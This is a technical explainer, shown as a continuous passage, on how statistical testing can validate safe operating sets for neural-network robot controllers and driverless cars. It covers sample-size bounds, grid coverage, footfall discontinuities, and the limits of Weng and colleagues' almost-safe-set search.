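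Guided search can reduce the number of simulations needed for falsification, but it doesn't do the same for validation. In the falsification competition, the tool CRLFal needed about 31 simulations to push a simulated car past a speed of 120, while 15,000 random simulations never did. Those random runs show, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.046% of inputs break the speed requirement. CRLFal's runs can't support such a bound because the tool steered them toward a failure.

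With importance sampling, testers try to use deliberately difficult runs for validation as well. They draw dangerous situations more often than these would normally arise, then give each result correspondingly less weight. Weng and colleagues object that the weights depend on how often each situation arises in normal use, which is hard to establish. This objection is strong for a claim about accidents on public roads, but weaker for a claim about starts drawn evenly from a candidate set, because the tester has defined that distribution and knows the weights exactly.

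Knowing how the system moves can also make each run more informative. If the state can change by only a limited amount in one step, the system can leave the set only from a band along its edge, so Weng and colleagues propose starting the tests in that band.

The one-variable robot from earlier follows x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t), with pushes of at most 0.1 and a candidate interval from −2 to 2. Within that interval, its lean changes by at most 0.3 per step, so only starts more than 1.7 from zero, which make up 15% of the interval, could leave it in one step. If 342 one-step tests from random starts in this band all stay inside the interval, the failure rate is at most 2% in the band and 0.3% over the whole interval.

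This works for variables such as the distance between two cars, which cannot jump. It is less useful for walking robots when the state consists only of the current and commanded speeds, because these leave out the tilt and momentum that lead to a fall. For example, the robot that fell in 3 of 10 attempts to go from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s started in the interior of its maker's claimed range.

No finite number of failure-free runs can prove that a system never fails. A system that fails once in a billion runs on average would still pass a million-run test 99.9% of the time. Additional failure-free runs only lower the upper limit on the failure probability.

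### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the starts in the test, so it can hide a start from which the robot often falls. Suppose the tester checks the maker's claim on a grid with points every 0.2 m/s, which gives 36 combinations of current and commanded speed. If the robot falls 30% of the time when going from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s and never falls otherwise, its average failure rate is 0.3/36, or 0.8%. The set then satisfies a 2% claim even though one ordinary command is dangerous. The robot could fall up to 72% of the time at that grid point before the average exceeded 2%.

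Choosing starting states from anywhere in the square, instead of on a grid, doesn't remove the problem. A 2% failure rate could come from a patch of about 0.14 by 0.14 m/s in which the robot always falls. Weng and colleagues point out that, for the same ε, a larger candidate set can contain a larger unsafe part. The formula doesn't include the size of the set, so 342 runs support the same percentage for a laboratory floor as for a whole city, even though 2% of a city is a much larger area.

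In the grid example, an operator who needs the change from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s all day faces a failure rate of 30%, not 0.8%. Disturbances can also differ from those in the test. Weng and colleagues assume that friction, foot contact and other unrecorded influences follow an unknown but fixed distribution that depends on how and where the tests take place. Their results support claims about simulated robots under those conditions, which may not include wet pavement.

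Independence is often the hardest assumption to meet on hardware. Suppose a robot always falls on one of twenty floor types and never on the others. A tester who picks one type at random and runs all 342 tests on it has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. The runs sample 342 commands but only one floor type. Motors that warm up during the day and a battery that drains can also make runs dependent on each other.

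Hardware testers also can't start a run in any state. A simulator can place a robot in mid-stride at 0.8 m/s with one foot on the ground, but a real robot has to walk into that state and may fall before the test begins. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that testers can freely reset the robot's state is not strictly valid in real-world tests, and they aim their method mainly at simulation.

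Finally, the evidence applies to only one version of the controller. Retraining changes the network's outputs and therefore p, so the count starts again from zero. After a small update, a company may want to count 200 successful runs of the old version, which would reduce the remaining requirement from 342 to 142. This assumes that the update left the failure rate unchanged, which is usually what the new tests are supposed to check.

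### Deaths per hundred million miles

The numbers become very large when the failure is a rare but serious harm. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to driverless cars. Here each mile counts as a run and a death counts as a failure. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At 95% confidence,

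N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a fatal crash. At the time, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. By the same formula, that record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

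Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure a death rate rather than show that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

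Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since come close to the 275 million figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving these cars, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, almost exactly the human rate of 2013.

But people have died in such crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, in San Francisco in January 2025. The Waymo was empty and stopped at a red light, and it was not at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The rider was thrown in front of another vehicle and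 later died in hospital.

With two deaths, the distance required by the binomial formula rises from 275 million to 578 million miles. Waymo's observed rate over the 271.3 million miles so far is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate, but the upper limit is 2.3, about twice the human rate. Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would lower Waymo's count, but a fair comparison would have to leave them out of the human rate too. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It also advises against comparing its cars with a national average, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

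For more common harms, the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. A large reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but these figures don't measure the death rate.

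These miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups of miles would give less statistical power, and it uses separate assessments to decide whether a new version is ready for the road. The pooled miles measure how safe the service has been so far. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, validating a single version by mileage would require leaving it unchanged for about 16 months, without a death, to reach 275 million miles.

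### What earlier evidence can add

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot measure the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the bound requires about 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, which would take 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

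Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived a similar limit in a different way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if the only evidence is that a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is only about one half. The calculation assumes that all failure rates are equally likely before testing, so a tester with good reasons to expect a low rate can be more optimistic.

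In practice, engineers also have other evidence, such as simulations, component tests and design reviews. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a reworking of Kalra and Paddock's problem to find how much the driving adds to the claims engineers could already make. According to the message, assumptions such as an unchanging system are normally wrong, but the calculation is still useful because a claim that lacks support under ideal conditions certainly lacks it under real ones.

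Engineers can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much failure-free runs should raise their confidence in a controller. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the controller never fails in the candidate set, and they know that a faulty controller would fail in 2% of runs. A faulty controller would pass 342 runs with probability 0.001, so after 342 successes the chance that the controller never fails rises to 99.9%.

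Now suppose a fault would cause failure in only one run in a million. A faulty controller would pass the 342 runs almost every time, so passing them raises the probability that the controller is perfect from 50% to only 50.01%. Testing can make "never fails" very probable only when earlier evidence has ruled out faults that rarely cause failures. That evidence is hard to get for a neural network with thousands or millions of trained parameters, because the network could fail only in a small region of unusual inputs.

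## How dimension, disturbance and discontinuity defeat test coverage

Random starts can miss a small region of failing states, so a tester may prefer to divide the candidate set into cells and start one run in each. In their paper on automated driving, Weng and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. The tester chooses a distance δ and places test states so that every state in the set differs from some test state by at most δ in each variable. Each test state is then the centre of a cell 2δ wide, and covering the set takes

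N ≥ |Φ| / (2δ)^n

runs, where |Φ| is the set's volume and n is the number of state variables. With two variables the volume is an area. For the robot maker's square of current and commanded speeds between 0 and 1 m/s, δ = 0.1 m/s gives 1/0.2², or 25 cells.

### How the count grows

The number of variables is an exponent, so it matters far more than the fineness of the grid. With ten cells per variable and 10 seconds per run, the totals are:

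| State variables | Cells | Time for one run per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 317,000 years |
| 60 | 10⁶⁰ | about 3 × 10⁵³ years |

More computing power helps only a little. A million simulators running in parallel at real-time speed would finish the twelve-variable grid in about four months, but two more variables would raise that to 32 years.

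The last row is roughly the size of the problem for a humanoid. Digit, one of the robots that Weng and colleagues tested, has 30 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed. Even a grid that divided each of these 60 variables into only "low" and "high" would have more than 10¹⁸ cells, and testing them all would take 365 billion years.

Controllers that act on camera images are even harder to cover with a grid of tests, since a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image has 10,000 variables. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) calls verifying such controllers computationally intractable. Most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera would produce, so a tester could put the grid over the scene instead, with variables such as the robot's position and the angle of the light. The tester would then need a way to generate each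 scene's image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that cameras lack analytical models, so researchers substitute surrogate models, some learned from data. A complete grid would then cover the surrogate's images, which may differ from the camera's.

A good choice of variables can greatly reduce the number of cells to test. Weng and colleagues describe one car following another with three variables, the two speeds and the gap. They note that another group used 15 dimensions for the same situation, partly because it included the test's duration in the state. A tester can also use wider cells for some variables than for others. In a simulation of two mobile robots avoiding each other, Weng and colleagues used six variables and gave each its own δ. By the formula above, their coarsest grid has 4 cells and their finest has 250,000.

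Testers of more complex machines usually accept partial coverage. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests a five-motor robot controller and reports how much of a reference grid the tests reached. It uses 4,603 tests because that many random runs without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Dividing the range of each of five motor positions into ten intervals would give a grid of 100,000 cells, so 4,603 runs could reach fewer than 5% of them.

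### When one run can stand for a cell

One run from the centre of a cell shows whether the whole cell is safe only if the system is deterministic and every starting state in the cell leads to the same outcome.

A Lipschitz bound is a precise way to say that nearby starts behave alike. It limits how fast behaviour can change between neighbouring states:

distance between f(s) and f(s′) ≤ L × distance between s and s′

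The one-variable robot follows x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t), and its candidate interval runs from −2 to 2. Suppose there are no pushes, and the tester knows that L is at most 1 but does not know the rule. With δ = 0.1 there are 20 cells. A one-step run from the centre of the outermost cell, at 1.9, lands at 1.71. Every other start in that cell lands within 0.1 of this, so none lands beyond 1.81. The other cells pass in the same way, so 20 one-step runs are enough to prove that the interval is safe for all time. The proof does not require tolerating a failure rate ε or a chance of error β.

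Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey methods that apply this argument to real verification problems. They confirm that the argument gives certainty for deterministic systems, whereas random sampling gives only a probability. But the number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The tester also needs a value for L. According to *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), guarantees over the whole state space are generally infeasible for a black box without such knowledge. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes L is known and calls this reasonable because many methods can estimate it from data. This defence is weak for a safety claim, because the data show only how steeply behaviour changes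 from one tested state to another. Behaviour can change more steeply in the untested gaps, which is also where an undiscovered failure would be.

Long runs also weaken the bound, because L applies again at every step. A controller that acts every 0.02 seconds takes 500 steps in a 10-second run. If the distance between two runs can grow by 1% per step, it can grow 145-fold over the run, or 39-billion-fold at 5% per step. One-step runs avoid this growth, but for a walking robot the tester must set and record the full state, which has dozens of variables.

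With pushes of up to 0.1 restored, a run from 1.9 might land at 1.81. The tester doesn't know what the push was, and it could have been anything from −0.1 to +0.1. If it was −0.1, a push of +0.1 would have taken the robot to 2.01, outside the interval, so the tester cannot use this run to show that even the centre of the cell is safe. If a second run from 1.9 lands at 1.62, the tester knows that the robot would have reached at most 1.72 without a push and at most 1.82 with the worst one. Adding 0.1 for the rest of the cell gives 1.92, so the cell passes.

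Two runs were enough here only because the tester knew the largest possible push and that it simply adds to the lean. Without such knowledge, each cell needs its own statistical test. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a cell's failure rate is at most 2% takes 342 failure-free runs, so 1,000 cells take 342,000 runs, or 40 days. For 99.9% confidence in all 1,000 conclusions together, each cell needs 684 runs, which doubles the total.

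The more a machine's behaviour varies, the more times each test must be repeated. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran a standard positioning test three times on an industrial robot arm and three times on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 mm every time, while the humanoid's average differed substantially between tests. Testing each cell only once might therefore be defensible for the arm, but not for the humanoid.

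### Why footfalls break the bound

When a foot hits the ground, the impact changes the robot's velocities almost instantly, and the result can depend on which foot lands first. *Decoupled limbs yield differentiable trajectory outcomes through intermittent contact* (Pace and Burden, 2016) illustrates this with a simulated trotting body on two rigid legs. If both legs land at the same moment, the body is not rotating afterwards. If one leg lands even slightly before the other, the body rotates at or above some fixed minimum speed.

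No Lipschitz bound can hold across such a jump. If two starts a distance d apart lead to rotation speeds that differ by J, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least J/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks. Smaller cells don't help either. *Piecewise-differentiable trajectory outcomes in mechanical systems subject to unilateral constraints* (2016) shows that every neighbourhood of a simultaneous landing contains starts from which one foot lands first and starts from which the other does.

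Neighbouring states are still informative in most places. Pace and Burden explain that the outcome varies continuously as long as the order of footfalls stays the same, and can do so even when the order changes if the limbs are suitably decoupled, for instance by soft joints. A real leg also has some give, which may turn a jump in the outcome into a very steep slope. But a tester of a black box does not know where the jumps and steep slopes are, so cannot tell which cells a single run can represent.

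The set of starting states from which a machine keeps walking can have an awkward shape even when the machine has very few variables and no noise. In *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2014) studied a model of two rigid legs joined at the hip, which walks down a gentle slope without a motor. Two numbers describe its state just after each footfall. The starts from which it keeps walking form a thin V with fractal-like slits in it, so a test at a cell's centre could succeed even though starts on either side fail. A controller is meant to widen this region, so a motorised robot's region need not be this thin, but its legs share the same instability, that of a pendulum balanced upside down.

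### Irregular failures in walking robots

In 2022, Weng and colleagues tested legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the robots failed in patterns that a coarse grid could easily miss.

Under the same push every two seconds, the robot survived at least 100 trials when stepping in place and at least 100 at 0.4 m/s, but fell in 2 of 5 at 0.2 m/s. If the risk of falling were the same at all three speeds, both falls would occur in those five trials only about once in 2,000 times. A tester who tried only 0 and 0.4 m/s would have found no failures.

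The same robot survived 100 trials with a push of 40 newtons along its direction of travel combined with 25 newtons from its left. When the 25 newtons came from its right, it fell in 5 of 10 trials. For the Cassie-HZDRL controller, Weng and colleagues traced a similar asymmetry to a drift of less than 5 cm in 10 seconds. The robot drifted left when walking at 0.2 m/s and right at 0.4 m/s, and the side from which it best withstood pushes also changed. The two-legged robot looks symmetrical, so a tester might reasonably have halved the grid by pushing from one side only.

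Another test switched the commanded speed back and forth between the lowest and highest speeds that the robot could hold. Cassie-RPPO, a recurrent neural network that controls the robot Cassie, followed the command when the switching was slow. When the switching was fast, the robot stayed near its current speed. It fell at frequencies in between. Testing only the slowest and fastest switching would have made the whole range look safe. Weng and colleagues add that frequently moving the speed joystick back and forth could also make the physical Digit robot fall under its manufacturer's own controller, until an update apparently fixed the problem.

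Later hardware tests also produced irregular results. Weng, Castillo and colleagues hit a Digit robot 36 times with a 6.4 kg ram driven by compressed air (*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, 2023). Under a partly learned controller, Digit recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s but fell after one at 3.216 m/s. Under the manufacturer's controller, it fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s.

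The 0.002 m/s difference in speed probably didn't change the outcome in the first pair. The ram's strikes weren't timed to the robot's step, so the robot may have been on a different foot at each impact. If so, the tester could keep the timing as a disturbance and repeat each impact many times, or record it as another state variable, which would multiply the number of cells. If the outcome instead changes abruptly between nearby impact speeds, the tester would need a finer grid to find the change, because repeating the same impacts wouldn't reveal it. These tests included too few impacts at each speed to distinguish the two explanations.

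### What an almost safe set hides

The almost safe set, which Weng and colleagues use in place of an absolutely safe one, combines the grid with a tolerated failure rate. A set is almost safe, for a given ε and δ, if there is some way to cover it with cells of half-width δ so that

P(a run from a randomly drawn cell centre fails) ≤ ε

As ε and δ shrink towards zero, the almost safe set becomes a safe set.

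The probability is an average over cells, so the definition does not limit the failure rate in any single cell. With 1,000 equally likely cells and ε = 0.02, the set is still almost safe if 20 cells fail every time and the other 980 never fail. Those 20 cells may be adjacent and make up one common manoeuvre.

A test of 342 runs would almost certainly catch that many. But if two cells always fail, the set passes about half the time, and the tester doesn't learn about those failures.

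The definition also considers only the centres of the cells. In the push tests, δ was 0.2 m/s for walking speed, so centres at 0 and 0.4 m/s are enough to cover every speed from −0.2 to 0.6 m/s. A speed of 0.2 m/s would then lie on the border between two cells and never be used as a start. For the push described above, a set containing 0.2 m/s could therefore count as almost safe even though the robot fell in 2 of 5 trials at that speed. Weng and colleagues did test at 0.2 m/s, but the definition did not require it.

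One reason to work with centres, as Weng and colleagues explain, is that a program can check whether a state belongs to the set by measuring its distance to the nearest centre, however complicated the set's shape. A tester can keep that advantage while drawing each starting state at random from anywhere in the chosen cell. The same number of runs then supports a claim about the set's whole volume.

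Finally, δ can be small even if some cells had no run. For the two mobile robots, Weng and colleagues report almost safe sets with ε = 0.001 at 90% confidence, which takes 2,302 failure-free runs. On the finest grid, which has 250,000 cells, that is fewer than one run per hundred cells.

### Testing only near the boundary

Weng and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the number of tests. The first is to start runs only near the set's edge, in the band from which the system could leave the set in one step.

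The shortcut saves the least work in high dimensions, where testers need it most, because almost all of a set then lies near its edge. In a grid with ten cells per variable, a band one cell deep around the edge leaves an interior eight cells wide in each variable, so with n variables the interior is 0.8^n of the grid. With three variables, the band contains 488 of the 1,000 cells, and the shortcut roughly halves the work. With twelve variables the band contains 93% of the cells, and with sixty it contains all but about two in a million. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the work their method requires still grows exponentially with dimension.

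The tester must know the largest possible step, which for two cars follows from the limits on their speed and acceleration. The recorded state must also include whatever leads to failure. The state recorded for the pushed robot did not include tilt or momentum, and the robot fell at 0.2 m/s, in the interior of the tested speed range.

The theorem printed in the driving paper also contains a slip. It requires a run that starts in the band to stay in the band, which would count a car as unsafe for moving away from danger. The companion letter by Weng and colleagues correctly requires the run to stay in the set.

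### Testing only the worst action

The second shortcut is for the tester to use only the action that brings the system closest to leaving the set during a run, instead of trying every permitted action. When one car follows another, the tester makes the lead car brake as hard as it can. Weng and colleagues found that choosing the lead car's acceleration at random took about five times as many samples to reach the same result.

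The shortcut assumes that the tester knows which action is worst in every state. That is plausible for cars in a single lane, since harder braking by the lead car always shortens the gap. Samari and colleagues describe the general property, called monotonicity. If one starting state is ahead of another in a suitable ordering, its trajectory stays ahead, so the extreme cases bound all the others. This property is easily lost. In the simulated tests where the lead car could also cut in, braking too early prevented a crash.

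Disturbance also makes testing harder, and the published definition handles it incorrectly. The definition ranks each action by where the system lands under the most favourable disturbance. Suppose the set ends at 2, action A always takes the system to 1.9, and action B takes it anywhere between 1.5 and 2.1. Under the most favourable disturbance, A reaches 1.9 and B only 1.5, so the definition selects A as the worst action and the tester never tries B, the only action that can take the system out of the set. Ranking actions by their least favourable outcome would fix this, but the tester would then need to know the worst disturbance as well as the worst action.

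Weng and colleagues later relaxed the requirement. Different ways of testing lead to the same safe set in the long run if each can produce every action that might take the system out of the set in one step. A tester who isn't sure which action is worst can therefore include every candidate, though excluding an action still requires knowing how the system responds.

The commercial controller on the legged robot Digit withstood a harder impact than one that made the robot fall, so a tester cannot assume that the hardest push is the worst one.

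## Estimating a safe set with no true one to compare it with

A tester who has refuted the maker's candidate set, or was never given one, has to find a set that can pass validation. In their 2022 paper on legged robots, Weng and colleagues start from a set that is almost certainly too large and cut away the parts that fail. They adapted this search from Weng and colleagues' earlier work on automated driving.

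### The search, step by step

The tester covers the whole range of interest with cells, and a program keeps a list of the cell centres it still treats as safe. The program also records links between states. If a safe run from state A reaches a state B outside the current set, the program adds B and links A to it. For a failure rate of at most 2% at 99.9% confidence, which takes 342 failure-free runs, the search goes as follows:

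1. Draw a start at random from the list and run the robot for up to 10 seconds.
2. If the robot falls, remove the start and all states linked to it, directly or through other states, and reset the count of safe runs to zero.
3. Put the states that the failed run passed through in a queue, and take the next starts from the listed centres nearest to them until the queue is empty.
4. If the run is safe but reaches a state outside the current set, add that state and reset the count to zero.
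5. If the run is safe and stays inside the set, and the queue is empty, add one to the count. Stop when the count reaches 342.

The links matter because if the robot can get from state A to state B and later falls from B, A was not safe either. The queue speeds up the search because failing states tend to lie near each other. It doesn't make the final count less reliable, because it has to be empty by then.

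In their 2021 letter, Weng and colleagues keep states removed from the set on a separate list and never readmit them. The 2022 procedure, as printed, has no such check, so a lucky run through a removed state could put it back in the set.

A robot with one variable shows the search at work. Its lean x grows by half at each step unless the controller corrects it, and the controller can correct at most 0.6 per step. For leans above 0.4,

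x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) − 0.6

and smaller leans go straight to zero. Negative leans behave the same way in mirror image, and the robot falls when |x| exceeds 2. A lean of 1.2 stays at 1.2. Smaller leans shrink and larger ones grow until the robot falls, so the largest safe set runs from −1.2 to 1.2.

Suppose the tester starts with the range from −2 to 2, divided into ten cells, each 0.4 wide. A run from the centre at 1.4 goes to 1.5, 1.65, 1.88 and 2.21, where it fails. The program removes that cell and starts the next run from 1.8, the remaining centre nearest to where the first run ended. This run fails in one step. The same happens on the negative side. The six remaining cells cover exactly −1.2 to 1.2, and the search stops after 342 safe runs from their centres.

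### Why every search ends in a validation

The final runs must be fresh, as Weng and colleagues require, because the program chose its set by deleting the states from which earlier runs failed. The absence of failures from the remaining states in those earlier runs is therefore no evidence that the set is safe.

Suppose a candidate set has 1,000 equally likely starts, of which 50 always fail. In 342 runs, about 14 of the 50 fail and the program removes them. That leaves 36 bad starts among 986, a failure rate of 3.7%. This smaller set would pass about 60% of the time if the tester kept the 328 safe runs and added only 14 more, but only about 3 times in a million with 342 fresh runs. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) likewise requires new validation samples at each iteration for a related family of design methods.

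A search therefore always takes at least as many runs as the validation at its end. In simulated push tests on the robot Cassie, at 99.99% confidence, Weng and colleagues needed 271 runs to find a set with ε = 0.1, 3,061 runs for ε = 0.01 and 18,482 for ε = 0.001. The final validations alone take 88, 917 and 9,206 runs, so the search took two to three times as many runs as validating an already proposed set.

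### Six controllers, and why "safer" has no single ranking

Weng and colleagues applied the search to six controllers in the MuJoCo simulator. Three, labelled HZDRL, are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning around hybrid zero dynamics, a model-based theory of walking. One controls Rabbit, a robot that moves only in a vertical plane, and the other two control Cassie and the humanoid Digit. Two more controllers, labelled HZD, control Cassie and Digit using the same theory without learning. The sixth is the recurrent network Cassie-RPPO.

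For Digit-HZDRL, they ran the search 15 times, with five random seeds for each of three kinds of test: single speed changes on flat ground, commands that switch back and forth, and speed changes on slopes. A search took 619 runs on average, or at most 1.7 hours of simulated walking. Of those 619, 116 ended in a fall or did not start properly, and 342 made up the final validation. The remaining 161 or so were safe but did not count towards the validation, for instance because a later fall reset the count.

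The resulting sets show where each controller is weak. Rabbit-HZDRL could speed up to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when told to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. Cassie-HZDRL was safe only when the commanded speed was close to its current speed. Digit-HZDRL and Cassie-RPPO could speed up and slow down safely throughout their own speed ranges.

Cassie-HZD has a slightly larger safe set than Digit-HZD, but one of them handles abrupt acceleration well and abrupt braking badly, while the other does the reverse. Ranking them by size would put Cassie-HZD first, but it would be the wrong choice for a job that mostly requires the manoeuvre it handles badly.

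Two such sets can be equally large and still have little in common. In a simplified example with six current speeds and six commanded speeds, one robot is safe whenever it keeps its speed or accelerates, and another is safe whenever it keeps its speed or slows down. Each set contains 21 of the 36 combinations, but they share only the six in which the speed doesn't change. A common measure of overlap divides the number of states in both sets by the number in at least one, which here gives 6/36, or 0.17.

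One controller is clearly safer than another only when its safe set contains the other's. On slopes, Digit-HZDRL's set contained all of Digit-HZD's. In other cases, an operator who knows how often each command will arise can weight the states by that frequency and compare the totals, but an operator with a different job may get the opposite ranking.

### What restarts do to the stopping rule

Each time the program changes the set and resets its count, a new candidate set gets a chance to pass by luck. If each bad candidate passes with probability at most β, the chance that at least one of m candidates passes wrongly can be as high as m·β. Dividing β by m restores the original limit:

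N ≥ ln(β/m) / ln(1 − ε)

Weng and colleagues do not make this correction. The figures in the table are not theirs, but use the same values of ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001.

| Candidate sets tested | Largest possible chance of accepting a bad set after 342 safe runs | Safe runs needed to keep that chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 342 |
| 10 | 1% | 456 |
| 100 | 10% | 570 |
| 1,000 | no useful limit | 684 |

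The real risk is probably much lower than 10%, because most of the rejected sets fail far too often to pass by luck. A set with a failure rate of 3% survives 342 runs only about 3 times in 100,000. The risk comes mainly from sets that fail just over 2% of the time, and a search that starts with a very bad set and improves it may produce few of these. Still, the correction takes little extra work, since the additional 228 runs would make the average Digit-HZDRL search 37% longer.

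Nobody knows in advance how many candidates a search will go through. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) therefore sets the sample size separately at each iteration so that, with the required confidence, every candidate the algorithm accepts is accurate enough. One way is to allow the k-th candidate an error probability of β/(k(k+1)), because these probabilities add up to at most β however long the search lasts. The first candidate then needs 377 safe runs and the hundredth needs 799.

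The 2021 letter contains a partial correction. Weng and colleagues repeat the whole search in rounds, using finer cells and multiplying β by a factor below one each time. With a factor of one half, the errors allowed across all rounds total less than 2β. But they do not correct for the restarts within a round.

### Errors that nobody can count

A tester grading an estimated safe set would count two kinds of error: states inside the set from which the robot can fall, and states outside it from which the robot would never fall. Counting either kind requires an independent record of which states are safe. For the lean example, a line of algebra provides that record. For a humanoid with a neural-network controller, the only evidence about a state is how runs from it ended, and the search has already used that evidence to draw the set.

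The final validation limits how often runs from the set fail, but nothing limits how many safe states the search has wrongly discarded. A search that discarded everything except standing still could easily pass validation. The 2021 letter proves that the search finds the largest safe set, if one exists, as the number of runs tends to infinity and the cells shrink to points. The proof gives no estimate of the error after 619 runs.

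The lean example can produce both errors. With eight cells, each 0.5 wide, the search returns −1 to 1 and wrongly excludes a sixth of the true safe set, because the cell centre at 1.25 fails and the search rejects the whole cell. With six cells, each two-thirds wide, the centre at 1 is safe, so the search returns −1.33 to 1.33. The robot always falls from a tenth of the states in that set. The validation doesn't catch this, because every test starts at a cell centre.

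*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes a search that assesses each point separately. After a fixed number of simulations, a point enters the safe set only if its failure probability is below a threshold at a stated confidence. This prevents a good average from masking a dangerous point, but it takes many simulations. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, a point tested on its own needs 148 runs without a failure to show with 95% probability that it fails less than 2% of the time. One of the paper's methods uses a Gaussian process to apply results from one point to its neighbours, which is risky for a robot whose behaviour changes abruptly with the order of its footfalls. Points with too few runs stay outside the set, so this search can also exclude safe states.

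### When repeated searches agree

One substitute for a true answer is to repeat the search and see whether it gives the same set. For speed changes on flat ground, Weng and colleagues ran it with five random seeds for each of the six controllers. At 99.9% confidence, the five sets were identical for every controller, an overlap of 1. At 99% confidence, the lowest overlap was 0.9. (The paper gives ε as 0.05 in its text and 0.02 in its captions, so the final validation at 99.9% took either 135 or 342 runs.)

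They note that an overlap below 1 doesn't make any of the sets wrong, because a system can have several almost safe sets. The sets can also overlap completely and still be wrong. In the lean example with six cells, every seed would lead to the same set from −1.33 to 1.33, with the same deadly tenth. The seeds share the simulator, the cells, the choice of variables and the rule for what counts as a fall, so a mistake in any of these affects all five searches equally.

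Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. Weng and colleagues simulated two mobile robots in the 2021 letter, with one robot either driving towards its own goals or trying to intercept the other. With a loose failure limit, interception gave smaller safe sets because it exposed more dangerous states. At ε = 0.001, the two ways of testing gave sets of about the same average size over 20 trials. But sets of the same size can still differ, as Cassie-HZD and Digit-HZD show, and both ways of testing again used the same simulator and cells.

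### Making test results repeatable

Even a single number, such as the G1 humanoid's average displacement in the 2025 positioning test, can be hard to reproduce. The test's standard, ISO 9283, recommends 20 to 50 samples per position. Weng and colleagues took 250 per trial, and later 700 in each of 200 trials, but the humanoid's averages still varied.

They found a similar problem with NADE, an accelerated driving test that estimates crash risk by importance sampling. They ran the published code in pairs of independent trials, stopping each trial when its estimate seemed precise to within 3%. The two estimates in a pair often differed widely. A likely reason is that a few rare crashes account for much of the estimate. A trial that has not yet sampled one of these crashes underestimates both the risk and the uncertainty, so it stops too early.

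Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, had proposed an earlier algorithm for repeatable risk estimates and tried it on push tests of an inverted pendulum and the robot Rabbit. It applied only to importance sampling with known distributions. The 2025 method covers more kinds of test, and its main idea is to round the results. Testers agree on a grid of intervals, collect enough samples to place the average within γ of the true value with confidence 1 − c, and report the midpoint of the interval in which their average falls. If two tests should agree with probability r, the intervals have width

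α = 2γ·[(1 − c) − √((1 − c)² − r)] / (1 − c)

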